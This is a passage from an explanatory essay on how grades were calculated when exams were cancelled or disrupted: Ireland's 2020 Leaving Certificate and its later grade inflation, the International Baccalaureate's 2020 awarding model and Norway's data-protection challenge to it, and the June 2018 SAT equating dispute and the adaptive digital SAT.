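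Most of the public argument was about schools' past results, but loosening the link to past national results probably affected more grades. The Irish Times' *Grade calculation* summarises the report of the National Standardisation Group, the officials who ran the process. Even if every school had been equally generous, just over 60% of higher-level grades would have had to fall by one grade to match past standards. In most cases the officials compromised between the schools' estimates and those standards. According to The Journal's *Leaving Cert 2020* (2020), 17% of final grades were lower than the school's estimate and 4% were higher.

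Based on schools' estimates, 13.8% of higher-level grades would have been H1, the top grade, compared with 5.8% in a normal year. The calculation reduced this to just over 9%. The department said calculated grades would have equal standing with those of other years, even though the share of H1s was more than 1.5 times the usual level.

Anthony Kelly, who compared the English and Irish systems in a journal article, argued in a blog post for the British Educational Research Association that the collapse of the policy had exposed a long-standing mistrust of teachers' ability to judge impartially. Even so, the Irish estimates suggest that some adjustment was reasonable. A teacher can be impartial between her own students and still give all of them the benefit of the doubt, and she cannot know how strict other schools have been.

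Foley gave figures for individual students in a written answer to the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2020). Of 57,598 students, 66% had at least one grade below the school's estimate, almost the same as the 68% in England. The shares were similar even though only 17% of grades fell in Ireland, against 39% in England, because Irish students had about seven results each and so had more chances to have one lowered. Around 13% were below their estimates in three or more subjects, and 23% did better than their estimate in at least one. Most of the cuts were small, with fewer than 2,000 of about 408,000 results falling by more than ten marks.

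In the same answer, Foley objected to the word "downgraded" because no student had a grade until the calculation was finished. That is technically correct, but "downgraded" suits the Irish results better than the English ones, because the Irish calculation started from the teacher's mark and changed it.

### Three mistakes in the code

On 30 September, more than three weeks after results day, the department announced that it had found two errors in the computer code. It hired Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, to check the rest, and ETS found a third.

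All three errors concerned the Junior Cycle results that officials used to judge the strength of a class. The calculation should have counted each student's Irish, English and mathematics results and their best two other subjects. A mistake in one line of code, written by the department's contractor, Polymetrika International, made it count the weakest two instead. The code also included Civic, Social and Political Education, which the designers had meant to leave out. When a student had not taken all three core subjects, the code filled the gap with the student's next best subject instead of a national average.

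The department ran the corrected code and raised the grades of 6,100 students, about one in ten. Of these, 5,408 went up in one subject, 621 in two and 71 in three or more, by one grade in each subject. The new grades came out on 3 October. The CAO then worked out who would have received a better offer in September with the new grades, and those students were to get the place at once or the following year.

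The errors had also raised some students' grades, and the department let them keep the higher grades. It would have been harsh to take back a grade from someone who had already started a course because of it. But places on popular courses are limited, so a student with correct grades might have missed one because another applicant's were too high, and the correction did not help that student.

This was formal unfairness, which is in principle the easiest kind to correct, but no student could have spotted it because the faulty figures were combined results for whole classes, which students did not have. Irish students could still see more than English ones. The department showed them their school's estimates and their final marks from 14 September, and their class rank from 28 September. The appeals process covered only mistakes in handling a student's data, so nobody could use it to challenge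 the teacher's judgement or the design of the calculation.

### A student at a successful school sues

Freddie Sherry attended Belvedere College, a private school in Dublin with strong Leaving Certificate results. His teachers' estimates were worth 542 CAO points, but his calculated grades came to 487, and he missed a place to study pharmacy at Trinity College Dublin, according to Greaney (2021), in *High Court dismisses legal challenge against Leaving Cert calculated grades process*. Sherry complained that Irish officials had ignored his school's past results, whereas many English students had complained that officials judged them by their school's record.

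He relied on the doctrine of legitimate expectation, under which a public body may have to keep a clear commitment if breaking it would be unfair. The Department of Education's *A Guide to the Calculated Grades Data Collection* had told students that school results from 2017 to 2019 would count. His barrister, Feichín McDonagh, argued that the minister had "jettisoned" a commitment to grades that were fair, accurate and comparable with other years, as BreakingNews.ie's *Legal Challenge Begins Into Leaving Cert Calculated Grading Process* reported.

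McDonagh also told the court about draft results from the department, which showed that Mount Anville, a fee-paying school in Dublin, would lose up to 70% of its usual high grades in some subjects once officials took out school records, while schools with weak records would gain (O'Loughlin, *Row over Leaving Cert grades reaches High Court*). These were not the final grades, but such a loss could happen if a school's pupils usually improve more after age 15 than others with the same Junior Cycle results. A prediction from those results would then be too low for them, and the school's record is the best evidence of that.

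The State replied that there was no reason to think Sherry would have done better if officials had used the school's record. Mr Justice Charles Meenan agreed in March 2021 and dismissed the case. Flood gives the fullest account of the judgment in *Student fails to overturn calculated grades from the 2020 Leaving Certificate*.

The judge accepted much of Sherry's argument. The minister had gone back on public commitments, and experts had testified that school records were a significant source of information for accurate grades. But Sherry had not shown that the change was unfair to him. In his subjects, Belvedere's estimates were between 5% and 30% above its results in previous years, so the judge found it "not at all surprising" that his marks had come down. Leaving out the school's record had made no substantial difference to his marks, and neither had the minister's decision to drop a "mapping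 tool", which was meant to prevent grade inflation and would have lowered about 58% of grades nationally.

Meenan also held that the minister had to produce grades that were both accurate and acceptable to the public, universities and employers, and that these aims could conflict. Balancing them was a policy decision that he thought a court should not interfere with. Even if Sherry had established a legitimate expectation, the public interest in an acceptable system would have outweighed it.

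The finding about Sherry's own marks is the most convincing part of the judgment, because it deals with whether the change harmed him. Public acceptance is a weaker argument, since a system can seem fair to most people when it isn't. Sherry's was the lead case for more than 60 others, and a student whose teachers had been strict might have had a better argument on the facts.

### Who had grounds to complain?

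Nadia, the chemistry student in the English example, would have been better off in Ireland. Her school had never had a top grade in chemistry, but that would not have counted against her, and her teacher's mark could have shown how far ahead of the class she was. Her grade would still have depended partly on her classmates' Junior Cycle results.

When Irish officials decided not to use schools' past results, they changed the reference group and therefore which students had grounds for complaint. The strongest complaint would come from a student at a very successful school whose teachers estimated cautiously, because the school's past results would have supported a higher mark.

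The complaint in England is still stronger, because a school's record could prevent an outstanding student from getting the top grade. In Ireland, the student at the successful school lost an unearned boost that earlier pupils' results might have given him. His contractual complaint is better, because the department had said it would use those results. But Sherry could still have registered for written exams in November after the minister changed the rules, although his exam results would have come too late for him to start university that autumn.

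### Higher marks for everyone, then less high

Students in 2021 could receive both examination grades and grades based on their teachers' judgements. When ordinary examinations returned in 2022, the State Examinations Commission, which runs them, kept overall results at their raised level by adding marks after the examiners had finished, which it calls the post-marking adjustment. Lower marks get a larger increase than higher ones, as The Echo's *Leaving Cert results* (2025) explains.

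The government held results at that level until 2024 and began to bring them down in 2025. The table combines figures from the national broadcaster RTÉ, The Echo's *Leaving Cert results* (2026) and The Irish Times' *Leaving Cert results grade inflation cut again as number of H1s falls* (2026).

| Year | Grades raised by the adjustment | Higher-level grades at H1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | None | 5.9% |
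| 2023 | 71% | About 15% |
| 2024 | 68% | About 15% |
| 2025 | 52.4% | 12.1% |
| 2026 | 35.5% | 10.1% |

Before the adjustment, the class of 2026 had much the same marks as the class of 2025, or slightly better ones, according to Casey (2026) in *Covid still in play*, so its lower grades were not due to worse work.

Unlike the 2020 calculation, the adjustment does not compare a student with classmates or with earlier pupils at the same school. It creates a difficulty between year groups, because people can apply to university with an older certificate. Suppose two students each earned a raw mark of 75%, one in 2024 and the other in 2026. An increase of 7% takes the first to just over 80%, an H2, while an increase of 4% takes the second to 78%, an H3. If both apply for the same course in 2026, the 2024 student has 11 more points for the same raw mark.

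About 20,000 people applied in 2026 with results from earlier years. Wilson reports in *Minister says grade inflation will continue until 2028* that Ciara Kelly, a presenter on the radio station Newstalk, had called the system "deeply flawed" and a "cruel" way to treat students. Her remarks don't show how many students agree, but the number of applicants with earlier results supports her criticism. Lower grades may not make courses easier to enter, either. The Irish Times (2025) expected the points for competitive courses to stay high in 2026.

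Hildegarde Naughton, the education minister in 2026, defended the gradual approach and described that year's results as "very much stable". The commission argued in the Connaught Telegraph's *Over 1,900 Mayo students set to learn Leaving Cert results online* (2026) that it had avoided a "cliff-edge". If it had stopped adding marks all at once, a single year group would have borne the whole disadvantage against older applicants, which the gradual plan spreads across several year groups.

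The teachers' union ASTI described the plan for 2026 to its members in *ASTI's State exam marking and assessment adjustments 2026-2028 (2025)*. The plan included a target of overall results just below those of 2020, but the results came out just above them. The Department of Education's *Minister McEntee confirms assessment adjustments for Leaving Certificate 2026* had raised the hope that 2027 might need no adjustment, but by August 2026 Naughton was promising a return to normal results only by 2028.

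Kelly had also suggested reducing the CAO points of people who sat the examination in 2024. This would be fairer in the relational sense, but it would devalue certificates the State had already issued. Those students could then complain of a broken commitment, much as Sherry did.

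## The International Baccalaureate, 2020: one scale for schools in many countries

In 2020 the International Baccalaureate (IB), a foundation based in Geneva, had to grade 170,343 diploma candidates from 146 countries, according to *Covid-19 and the International Baccalaureate*, a post on the blog of CASS, a language research centre at Lancaster University. The IB's Diploma Programme is a two-year pre-university course. Students take six subjects, each graded from 1 to 7, and can earn three further points, for a maximum of 45. Written exams normally count for most of the marks. The IB cancelled them in March 2020 and issued calculated grades in early July, more than five weeks before England's A-level results day.

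Many of these students were competing for the same university places, so a 6 in chemistry had to mean the same in Norway as in India, even before any university converted it into local marks.

### Coursework, predictions and the school

The International Baccalaureate's *Awarding May 2020 results further information* lists three inputs to the grades. The first was coursework, which teachers usually mark and IB examiners check by sample. In 2020 the examiners marked all of it, more than 920,000 pieces. England's exam boards had no such outside marking to use that summer.

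The second input was the grade teachers predicted for each student in each subject. Universities use these predictions to make provisional offers. The International Baccalaureate told schools in a letter that predictions would be an "active element" in deciding final marks in 2020.

The IB called the third input "school context". It calculated a factor for each subject at each school and applied it to every student who took that subject there at the same level. The factor reflected how accurate the school's past predictions had been and whether its students had tended to do better or worse in exams than in coursework. Antony Furlong, who managed the IB's assessment research, said in a video that this created "a bespoke equation" for every school, according to *Meet the Secret Algorithm That's Keeping Students Out of College* (Wired, 2020).

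Human Rights Watch counted 94 schools that had no past results. For these schools, the IB used a formula based on pooled data from all the schools that taught the subject.

The IB did not publish the formula. *How M20 IB grades were calculated* describes an attempt by two people, one of them anonymous, to work it out. They found that one general model broadly fitted every subject, with weights that varied by school, subject and level. This is hard to reconcile with the IB's statement that predictions carried the same weight for all students, unless the IB meant all students in the same class.

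### The same work in different countries

Suppose Elin goes to school in Norway, Rohan in India and Mei in Hong Kong. All three take higher-level chemistry. Examiners give each student's coursework a 6, and their teachers predict a 6. Suppose students with those two grades usually finish with 66 marks out of 100 after the exams, and that a final grade of 6 starts at 64 marks. These figures are invented. The table adds the school factor to the 66 marks, which may be simpler than what the IB did.

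| Student | Coursework | Prediction | Mark before school factor | School factor | Final mark | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elin | 6 | 6 | 66 | +1 | 67 | 6 |
| Rohan | 6 | 6 | 66 | −5 | 61 | 5 |
| Mei | 6 | 6 | 66 | None | 66 | 6 |

Earlier chemistry students at Rohan's school scored, on average, five marks less than their coursework and predictions suggested, so he loses five marks and gets a 5. Mei's school is new to the IB, so she gets the worldwide figure. The country makes no difference, and two schools on the same street could have had different factors.

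A reasonable argument for taking marks off Rohan is that if his school has always predicted too generously, his predicted 6 is weaker evidence than Elin's. Ignoring this would reward students whose teachers exaggerate. In Gulf Times' *Global exam grading algorithm under fire for suspected bias*, a Thomson Reuters Foundation story, Grace Abuhamad, a policy adviser at the Canadian company Element AI, said school context could help counter schools that inflated coursework marks or made unrealistic predictions. Examiners marked all the coursework in 2020, so the predictions were the greater worry, although a teacher could still have given a student too much help with it.

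But the five marks are an average. Some of the earlier students may have panicked in exams, or had a poor teacher who has since left. If Rohan is good at exams, he loses marks for a weakness he does not have, and without an exam he cannot show that he does not have it.

The average is also less reliable in a small class, because one or two unusual students can shift it. Constance Lavergne, a parent in the UK who worked with data analysts, made this point to Wired after her son did not get into his preferred college. England used teachers' estimates for very small classes, but the IB mentioned no such exemption in its July statement.

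Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, called the use of other schools' data a "red flag" because it meant the IB had calculated some students' grades differently from others'. He is right that the IB treated students unequally, but this did not always hurt students at new schools. Mei, for example, does better than Rohan because her school has no history.

### Did earlier students' results count?

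In July the IB said that each school's "own record was built into the model", and that this made the grades fair for the whole year group. In August, in its *IB update on May 2020 Diploma Programme and Career-related Programme results*, it said that school context "was not based on previous cohorts' performance", and described it instead as a relationship between the accuracy of predictions, performance in coursework and exams, and final results.

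These statements can be reconciled. At one school, students might usually get 4s after teachers predict 4s, and at another, 6s after teachers predict 7s. If the IB adjusted only for the gap between predictions and results, it would mark down students at the second school but not the first, despite the second school's better results. Nadia, the English chemistry student whose school had never had an A*, could have got a top grade under this system.

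So the August statement is correct if "performance" means how high the earlier grades were, but misleading if readers take it to mean that earlier students' results played no part. Rohan loses five marks because of the gap, which the IB could measure only from those students' exam results.

*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on algorithmic bias, makes a similar distinction about England. It accepts adjustments based on how a school's teacher grades have compared with its exam results, provided that few teachers leave and the school's grading habits are stable, but it objects to making individual students' grades fit the detailed pattern of the school's past grades. By that standard, the IB's factor was easier to defend than England's calculation.

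Iris Palmer, an education policy adviser at the think tank New America, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that a school's history could be a poor guide where teacher turnover was high. Joe Lumsden, the secondary principal of an international school in Bangalore, worried that the IB had lowered the grades of bright students at struggling schools. "We just don't know," he said. The IB could have answered him by publishing the formula.

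### "Not a computer-based algorithm"

The IB also insisted that the grades came from "an IB awarding model, not a computer-based algorithm". Experts told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the model was an algorithm, and the IB's description of it fits the definition of one as a fixed series of steps that turns inputs into a result.

Others, including the business-school paper *What Happens When AI is Used to Set Grades?*, called the model artificial intelligence. Both views appear in *Incident 78* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to AI. Its summary refers to an AI system, but reviewers added a note that the harm came from a statistical algorithm that did not meet their definition of AI. "Statistical algorithm" better fits what is known of the model.

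The IB had some reason to stress the human work involved, since more than 12,000 examiners took part, but students objected to the use of other people's results and the secrecy of the formula. If a person had done the calculation by hand, Rohan would still have got a 5 without knowing how it was calculated.

The choice of words could matter more in law, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, restricts important decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing". In *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR*, Cyndecka, a law professor at the University of Bergen, argues that teachers' predictions did not take the IB's model outside this rule, because people supplied some of the inputs but an automatic calculation produced the grade. Review of each grade by a person with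 the power to change it would affect whether the rule applied. The GDPR's general requirements of fairness, accuracy and transparency apply whether or not a person is involved, and a Norwegian regulator soon relied on them.

### Complaints from several countries

Anahita Nagpal, an 18-year-old in Göttingen, Germany, had a place and a scholarship at New York University that depended on her IB results. Her grades were lower than she expected, and she feared they would not get her into a German medical school either. She planned to sit exams in November, for about €700. In Colorado, Isabel Castaneda failed several courses, including higher-level Spanish, her native language. She lost university credits she had counted on to shorten her degree, and said this would cost her thousands of dollars.

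A visual arts teacher in the United States said she had been cautious in her predictions, but all except one of her students got lower grades than she predicted. A deputy head in Britain wrote to the education secretary that the results looked randomly generated, according to Tes' *School leader criticises ‘randomly generated’ IB grades* (2020). Human Rights Watch reported protests by principals in Britain, Hong Kong, India, Finland and Norway.

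One student complained in Times Higher Education's *Controversy erupts over final International Baccalaureate results* (2020) that he had dropped from a predicted 43 points to 35, while a friend had risen from 34 to 36. He suspected that the IB had fitted the school's results to its past distribution, but his example does not show this. If the two took the same subjects at the same school, they had the same school factors, so those factors would not easily explain why one score rose and the other fell. Low coursework marks might explain the difference, but he had no way to find out how much each input had contributed.

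A maths teacher in the Middle East complained that his students had submitted their coursework before the IB announced that coursework would help decide the calculated grades. Some students elsewhere had not yet submitted theirs, so they could put extra effort into it, knowing that they had no exams to revise for. This was unfair in the relational sense, because students were competing on work they had done under different conditions, and better statistics about the school could not correct it.

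The organisers of an online petition asked for free re-marks, free retakes and an explanation of the grades. The petition had almost 25,000 signatures by August, but parents and teachers signed as well as students. The IB's own figures are better evidence of discontent. Nearly a quarter of the schools that received results (about 700 of 3,020) asked for a review, which meant collecting evidence for their students' cases. However, a school might ask on behalf of one student or a whole year group.

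News coverage is a poor guide to the extent of the dispute. Canada had 11,962 diploma candidates, the second-highest number in the world, but the researcher writing for CASS found no original Canadian reporting on the dispute in July. O'Hare and Amparbeng, in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*, point out that students scattered across the world found it harder to protest together and had no single politician to hold responsible. English students, by contrast, could gather outside the education ministry in London.

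### The same average as before

The IB replied that overall results had hardly changed. The average score was 29.90 points, compared with 29.62 in 2019. The pass rate rose from 77.83% to 79.10%, according to Cherwell's *IB results day* (2020).

These figures rebut the claim that the IB marked down the whole year group, but they cannot show whether it gave each student the right grade. If the IB had handed out the same 170,343 final scores at random, the average, the pass rate and the number of perfect scores would have been the same, yet almost every student would have had good reason to complain.

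Less extreme errors can also cancel out. If ten students each get six points too few and 60 others each get one point too many, the average stays the same. The ten may still lose their university places, and the 60 are unlikely to complain publicly.

The IB had also planned the stable average. Before the results, it told schools that overall outcomes would look similar to those of May 2019 unless there was clear evidence that the cohort had changed. Matching the earlier average shows that the IB kept this promise, but it is not independent evidence that the model worked.

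A worldwide average can also hide large changes within a country. Times Higher Education reported that a third fewer students in Hong Kong got perfect scores than in 2019, but perfect scores are rare, so some of the fall may have been chance.

The IB had a stronger reply to students who compared their grades with their teachers' predictions. It said that in a normal session 55% of students get "at least a grade different" from what their teachers predicted, so a grade below the prediction does not prove a mistake. To judge the complaints, one would need to know how many students normally fall eight or ten points below their predictions, and how many did so in 2020.

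Tests on past results, like those Ofqual published for its own model, would also help. The IB told Wired that it had checked its system against five years of past results, but declined to answer questions about the system.

### Norway's draft order

Unhappy students and parents in Norway wrote to their government. On 16 July the Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research asked the IB to explain how its grading differed from that of a normal year, in a letter titled *Request for information regarding the assessment and awarding model* (2020). Students also complained to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, which could act because grades are personal data and the GDPR applies in Norway, though it is outside the European Union.

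In early August the authority sent the IB a draft decision, and the IB had until 21 August to respond. Privacy Kit's newsletter *we intend to order them to redo the awarding of grades* (2020) takes its title from the authority's announcement.

According to *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022), the authority thought the grades were unfair because students reasonably expected them to reflect their own work, knowledge and achievements. It also thought that using school context and historical data could lead to discrimination according to the school a student attended. Finally, it found that the IB lacked transparency because it had refused to explain its model further to students or to the authority.

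The fairness argument is that the IB broke an expectation, treated students unequally and disregarded what each student deserved. This is persuasive, but it should not rule out every use of a school's history. If the IB accepted all teachers' predictions at face value, students with strict teachers could also complain that they were discriminated against because of their school.

More surprisingly, the authority held that the grades were inaccurate because they did not reflect the individual student's academic level. The IB could have replied that using a school's history makes predictions more accurate on average, and that nobody could know what a particular student would have scored in an exam that never took place. Both positions make sense, because a grade can be used to predict an exam result or to record what a student has achieved. Rohan's 5 might be the best available prediction,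 but as a record of his chemistry it includes a loss of five marks unrelated to anything he did. Employers and universities read a grade as a record of achievement, which favours the authority's view.

O'Hare and Amparbeng add that established schools might have gained an advantage over new ones from their longer history of results. A longer history should make a factor more reliable but not necessarily higher, as Rohan's case shows.

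The draft order concerned students in Norway, but limiting it to them would have been difficult. If the IB had regraded only those students, their grades would have been on a different scale from those of everyone else with the same diploma. A British data protection specialist argued in *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (Information Rights and Wrongs, 2020) that regulators across Europe would then presumably have had to investigate as well.

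### The August regrading

On 17 August, the day England abandoned its calculated A-level grades, the IB issued new grades, none lower than before. In each subject, students received the grade that examiners had given their coursework, as long as their teacher's prediction was no more than one grade below it. The first three rows of the table are the IB's examples, and the last is an invented case that falls outside the rule.

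| Predicted grade | Coursework grade | Original final grade | Revised final grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Rohan's chemistry grade would rise to a 6, the same as Elin's and Mei's. He could also check the result himself from his two grades and the published rule, which he could not have done in July.

School context could still affect a student's grade, however. Suppose two students each had a predicted 7 and a coursework grade of 5. One got a 6 in July, helped by a favourable school factor, and the other got a 5. The first would keep the 6, because no grade could fall, and the second would stay on a 5.

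Students who were better at exams than at coursework also had grounds for complaint. Coursework normally makes up the smaller part of a grade, but it now decided most of it. ThinkIB's *IB results (Covid2020)* quotes the IB's promise, made before the results, to take account of any worldwide tendency for students to do better in exams than in coursework. The new rule made no such allowance, and it also made the difference in coursework deadlines matter more.

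A student group asked the IB to award the grades teachers had predicted instead, as England had done. The IB answered that it had real student work to assess and that predictions were often wrong. This was a good reason, because examiners had marked the coursework to one standard in every country, whereas thousands of teachers had made the predictions.

The group estimated that about 20,000 students were still unsatisfied, according to Tes' *Legal challenge possible over IB results* (2020). That would be about 12% of candidates, but the group gave no basis for its estimate. A school leader wrote in Tes' *‘There are no fairy-tale endings in the IB fiasco’* (2020) that the new grades could come too late for students who had already lost a university place.

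### No final ruling

The IB's lawyers denied that it had broken the GDPR. They also argued that Norway had no authority over the case because the IB ran the relevant work from Cardiff, as Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020) reports. On that view, the case belonged to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator.

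The Norwegian authority later told Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna that it had passed its facts and findings to the ICO, but they report no final order from either regulator. The draft therefore remains a regulator's provisional opinion and does not settle whether a school's past may count towards a student's grade.

In December 2020 the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2020) wrote to the IB on behalf of some students, asking it to reconsider their cases and give proper weight to their teachers' predictions. The firm called the August method "opaque", which is an odd description because the IB had published the rule with worked examples. But the firm was right that the rule gave predictions very little influence.

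### Exams in some schools and not in others

In 2021 some IB schools held exams, while others, including all those in the UK, took a non-exam route. Teachers on the non-exam route had to predict grades with the help of a guide based on three years of their school's results, excluding 2020.

Stuart McWilliams, head of the King Fahad Academy in London, objected in Tes' *International Baccalaureate 'algorithm defies logic'* (2021) that his school had to choose from a list of grades from the IB, and that if no student had got a 7 in those three years, nobody could get one in 2021. The IB replied that the data were only part of a "generous guide", which it would consider adapting if teachers thought it did not reflect their students' abilities. It added that schools had welcomed an almost identical system in November 2020.

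If McWilliams was right, the 2021 system was closer to England's abandoned calculation than the IB's own 2020 model was, because it used the level of a school's past grades and not just the gap between predictions and results. The IB's offer to change the guide would reduce the effect of past grades, but a school with its first outstanding chemist would have to make a case for her. An equally good student at a school that held exams could get a 7 by writing good enough answers, and both students would apply to universities with the same diploma.

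## The SAT: fewer mistakes but a lower score

Students who take the SAT, the American university admissions test, on different dates answer different questions. College Board, which runs the test, has to make their scores comparable. In the summer of 2018, thousands of students refused to believe that it had done so.

The SAT was then a paper test. Its mathematics section had 58 questions and was scored from 200 to 800. College Board added this score to one on the same scale for reading and writing. According to College Board's *SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2017), each correct answer was worth one mark, and a table converted the raw mark to the scaled score. Each version of the test had its own table.

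### How equating works

The tables come from equating. In the simplest case, described earlier, an authority adds the same number of marks to everyone who sat the harder paper. This fails near the top, where a student with 58 out of 58 on the harder paper would get more than full marks. A common alternative is to match each score on one paper with the score on the other that the same share of equally able students reach.

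Suppose two large groups of equally able students each take one version of a 58-question test. The figures are invented.

| Students with this result or lower | Correct answers, harder version | Correct answers, easier version | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 36 | 520 |
| 75% | 40 | 46 | 600 |
| 90% | 48 | 53 | 680 |
| 97% | 54 | 57 | 750 |
| 100% | 58 | 58 | 800 |

Half the students get 30 or fewer questions right on the harder version and 36 or fewer on the easier one, so both results convert to 520. Suppose Leah takes the harder version in March and gets 48 right, for a score of 680. In June she takes the easier version and gets 50 right. That falls between 46 and 53 in the third column, so her score is about 650. Her score drops 30 points even though she answered two more questions correctly, because a larger share of students get at least 50 right on the easier version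 than get at least 48 right on the harder one.

Mistakes also lower the score more on the easier version. A student who gets ten questions wrong on the harder version scores 680, an average loss of 12 points per mistake. On the easier version, a student scores 680 after only five mistakes, or 24 points per mistake.

The students who take the test in March and June may not be equally able. A testing organisation can allow for this by putting some of the same questions in both versions. If the June group does better on the shared questions, it is the stronger group, and the organisation accounts for that when deciding which version was harder.

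### Does it matter who else takes the test that day?

Many people call this grading on a curve, which usually means fixing in advance how many people get each grade. Under a curve, Leah could get a lower grade because she took the test alongside an unusually strong group. College Board rejects the comparison in *Scoring and Equating* (2019), where it describes a student's score as "never affected by another student's performance".

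A student's SAT score should not depend on who else takes the test that day. If 1,000 brilliant students joined the June sitting, they would also do very well on the shared questions, so the conversion table should stay the same. Some Indian examinations, by contrast, use a candidate's percentile within a single sitting.

"Never" is slightly too strong, because the table comes from other students' answers. College Board needs those answers to find out how hard the questions are, but it does not use them to limit how many people can score 700.

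### The June 2018 test

About 340,000 students took the SAT in June 2018, according to *When Up is Down* (2018), an article by the American test-preparation company Compass Prep. Many found the mathematics section unusually easy, and they were right. When College Board released the scores in July, a mother told the company that her child "did better, but worse!"

Rochelle Zaks, a student from Pennsylvania, and her tutor had calculated that she could get nine or ten mathematics questions wrong and still score 700. She got only five wrong and scored 690, she told the American broadcaster Voice of America (*Students Say June SAT Failed Them*). The news site Inside Higher Ed quoted a parent of twin daughters, one of whom
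made five mistakes in March and scored 760, while the other made six in June and scored 670.

The table compares the June scores with those for the same number of mistakes on other versions. The figures for five mistakes come from Zaks and the twins' parent, and the rest come from Compass Prep.

| Mistakes out of 58 | June 2018 score | Score on another version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 720 | 770 (May 2017) |
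| 5 | 690 | 760 (March) |
| 8 | 650 | Up to 740 (a released test) |
| 13 | 600 | 650 (May 2018) |

Students used the hashtag #rescoreJuneSAT to ask College Board to score the test again. A petition drew more than 22,000 signatures, equal to about 6% of the number of test takers, but some signatures came from around the world, and signers had not necessarily taken the June test. On 16 July a few students protested outside College Board's headquarters in New York. One of them, Saskia Van Horn, had taken the SAT for the fourth time, hoping for more financial aid, and her score had gone down.

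College Board replied by email that the scores were accurate. It explained that one wrong answer on an easier test could count as much as two or three on a harder one, and said that equating "ensures fairness for all students".

### Was the conversion wrong?

Most of the complaints were based on the number of mistakes. The twins' parent asked how a difference of one question could change a score by 90 points. But the daughters had answered different questions, and one more mistake on a much easier test can reflect a considerably weaker performance. If College Board equated the two versions properly, the comparison shows only that the June version was easier.

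Shiva Pentakota, a student from Atlanta, tried to show that it was not. He and his friends bought reports that listed each question as easy, medium or hard, and counted more hard questions in June's reading section than in March's. The check was sensible, but three broad labels are a crude measure of difficulty, so a test can contain more questions labelled hard and still be easier overall. His count also covered only reading, while most of the anger was about mathematics.

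Better evidence comes from Compass Prep's *What Happens When an SAT is Too Easy?* (2018). The company sells courses for the test and might benefit if anxious students retook it, but on this point its analysis supported College Board. In both June 2017 and June 2018, the average total score was 1111 and 6.65% of students scored 1400 or more. Similar students take the test each June, so an overly harsh conversion should have lowered these figures.

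The International Baccalaureate also defended its 2020 grades by citing a stable average, but it had planned that average in advance. Equating does not force the average to stay the same, so the match in the SAT results is more informative.

The company also compared the mathematics sections of May and June. June's students got 4.3 more questions right on average, although their scaled scores suggested they were slightly weaker. Allowing for this, the company estimated that June's version was about five questions easier. The conversion tables differed by the same amount, with a 650 requiring 45 correct answers in May and 50 in June.

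This check is limited because its small correction for ability relies on the scaled scores, which students were disputing. The average is also weak evidence about the highest scores, for which the company had no comparable figures. College Board keeps its detailed equating data secret. Still, nothing in the published results suggests that it made a mistake.

Using May's table for June, as some students wanted, would have created the unfairness that equating is meant to prevent. A June student with 45 correct answers would have received 650 instead of 600, the same score as a May student who answered 45 harder questions correctly.

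### An easy test separates strong students poorly

Another objection, which holds even if every conversion was correct, is that the June test had too few hard questions. To distinguish excellent math students from very good ones, a test needs questions that the excellent students will usually get right and the very good ones will often get wrong. Compass Prep counted the questions that fewer than 40% of students answered correctly. There were 19 in December 2017, 12 in May 2018 and only five in June.

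With so few hard questions, scores near the top of the scale depended on careless mistakes. In June, one mistake lowered a student's score to 770, two to 750, three to 720 and four to 700. Nobody could score 710, 730, 740, 760, 780 or 790.

Suppose a student can solve every question but has a 1 in 50 chance of making a careless slip on each one. Without any change in her mathematical ability, she has a 31% chance of making no slips and scoring 800, a 37% chance of scoring 770, a 21% chance of 750 and an 11% chance of 720 or less. On the May 2017 version, she would still have scored 770 with three slips.

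The Princeton Review, another test-preparation company, made the same criticism. It generally accepted equating, but said June's test was far too easy to distinguish among students who scored 650 or higher. The test lacked the "cushion" for careless errors that a typical version gives these students.

Compass Prep compared June's SAT with the PSAT, a preliminary test for younger students. College Board caps the PSAT's mathematics scale at 760 because the test is too easy to measure anything higher, yet June's SAT was easier than any of the eight recent PSATs. A perfect paper on the SAT must always earn 800, however easy the questions are. Compass Prep doubted that equating alone would have given June's perfect papers an 800.

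Unlike harsh marking, poor separation pushes some scores too high and others too low, so the average stays the same. Compass Prep concluded that about as many students gained as lost. A student who was unlucky with her slips will find little comfort in someone else gaining 30 points, especially if both applied to the same college.

Students also had some reason to expect June's scoring to resemble that of earlier tests. College Board never promised that five mistakes would earn a particular score, but it had published earlier tests and their scoring tables, and Zaks used that sort of information to set her target. On almost 50 released versions of the previous SAT, the number of correct answers needed for a 650 in mathematics had ranged only from 40 to 44. In its 2019 explanation, College Board still described differences between versions as "not great" and gave an example in which six mistakes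 on one test earned the same score as eight on another, but the difference in June was much larger.

Compass Prep thought College Board should have rejected the test before anyone took it, which would have avoided most of this. Once students had their scores, there was no good remedy. Cancelling the scores would have hurt students who did well, and rescoring could not make up for the hard questions missing from the test. Students could retake the SAT, which most candidates in 2020 could not do with their exams in time for university, but they had to pay another fee and have a Saturday free.

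### The digital SAT adapts to the student

College Board has since replaced the paper test with one that chooses questions partly based on how well a student is doing. Students abroad began taking it in March 2023, and most students in the United States a year later. It lasts two hours and 14 minutes instead of three hours, according to College Board's *How Scores Are Calculated*.

Each section now has two halves, called modules. Everyone's first module mixes easy, medium and hard questions. The testing app then makes a provisional estimate of the student's ability and opens either a harder or an easier second module. The student cannot go back to the first module. College Board's *Digital SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2024) explains that the dividing line is based on the median performance of past students, so roughly half of students should get each second module.

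A simple count of correct answers would be unfair here, because students answer questions of different difficulty. College Board instead uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate a student's ability to the chance of answering a particular question correctly. For a multiple-choice question, the formula is:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- P is the chance that the student answers correctly.
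- θ (theta) is the student's ability.
- b is the difficulty of the question.
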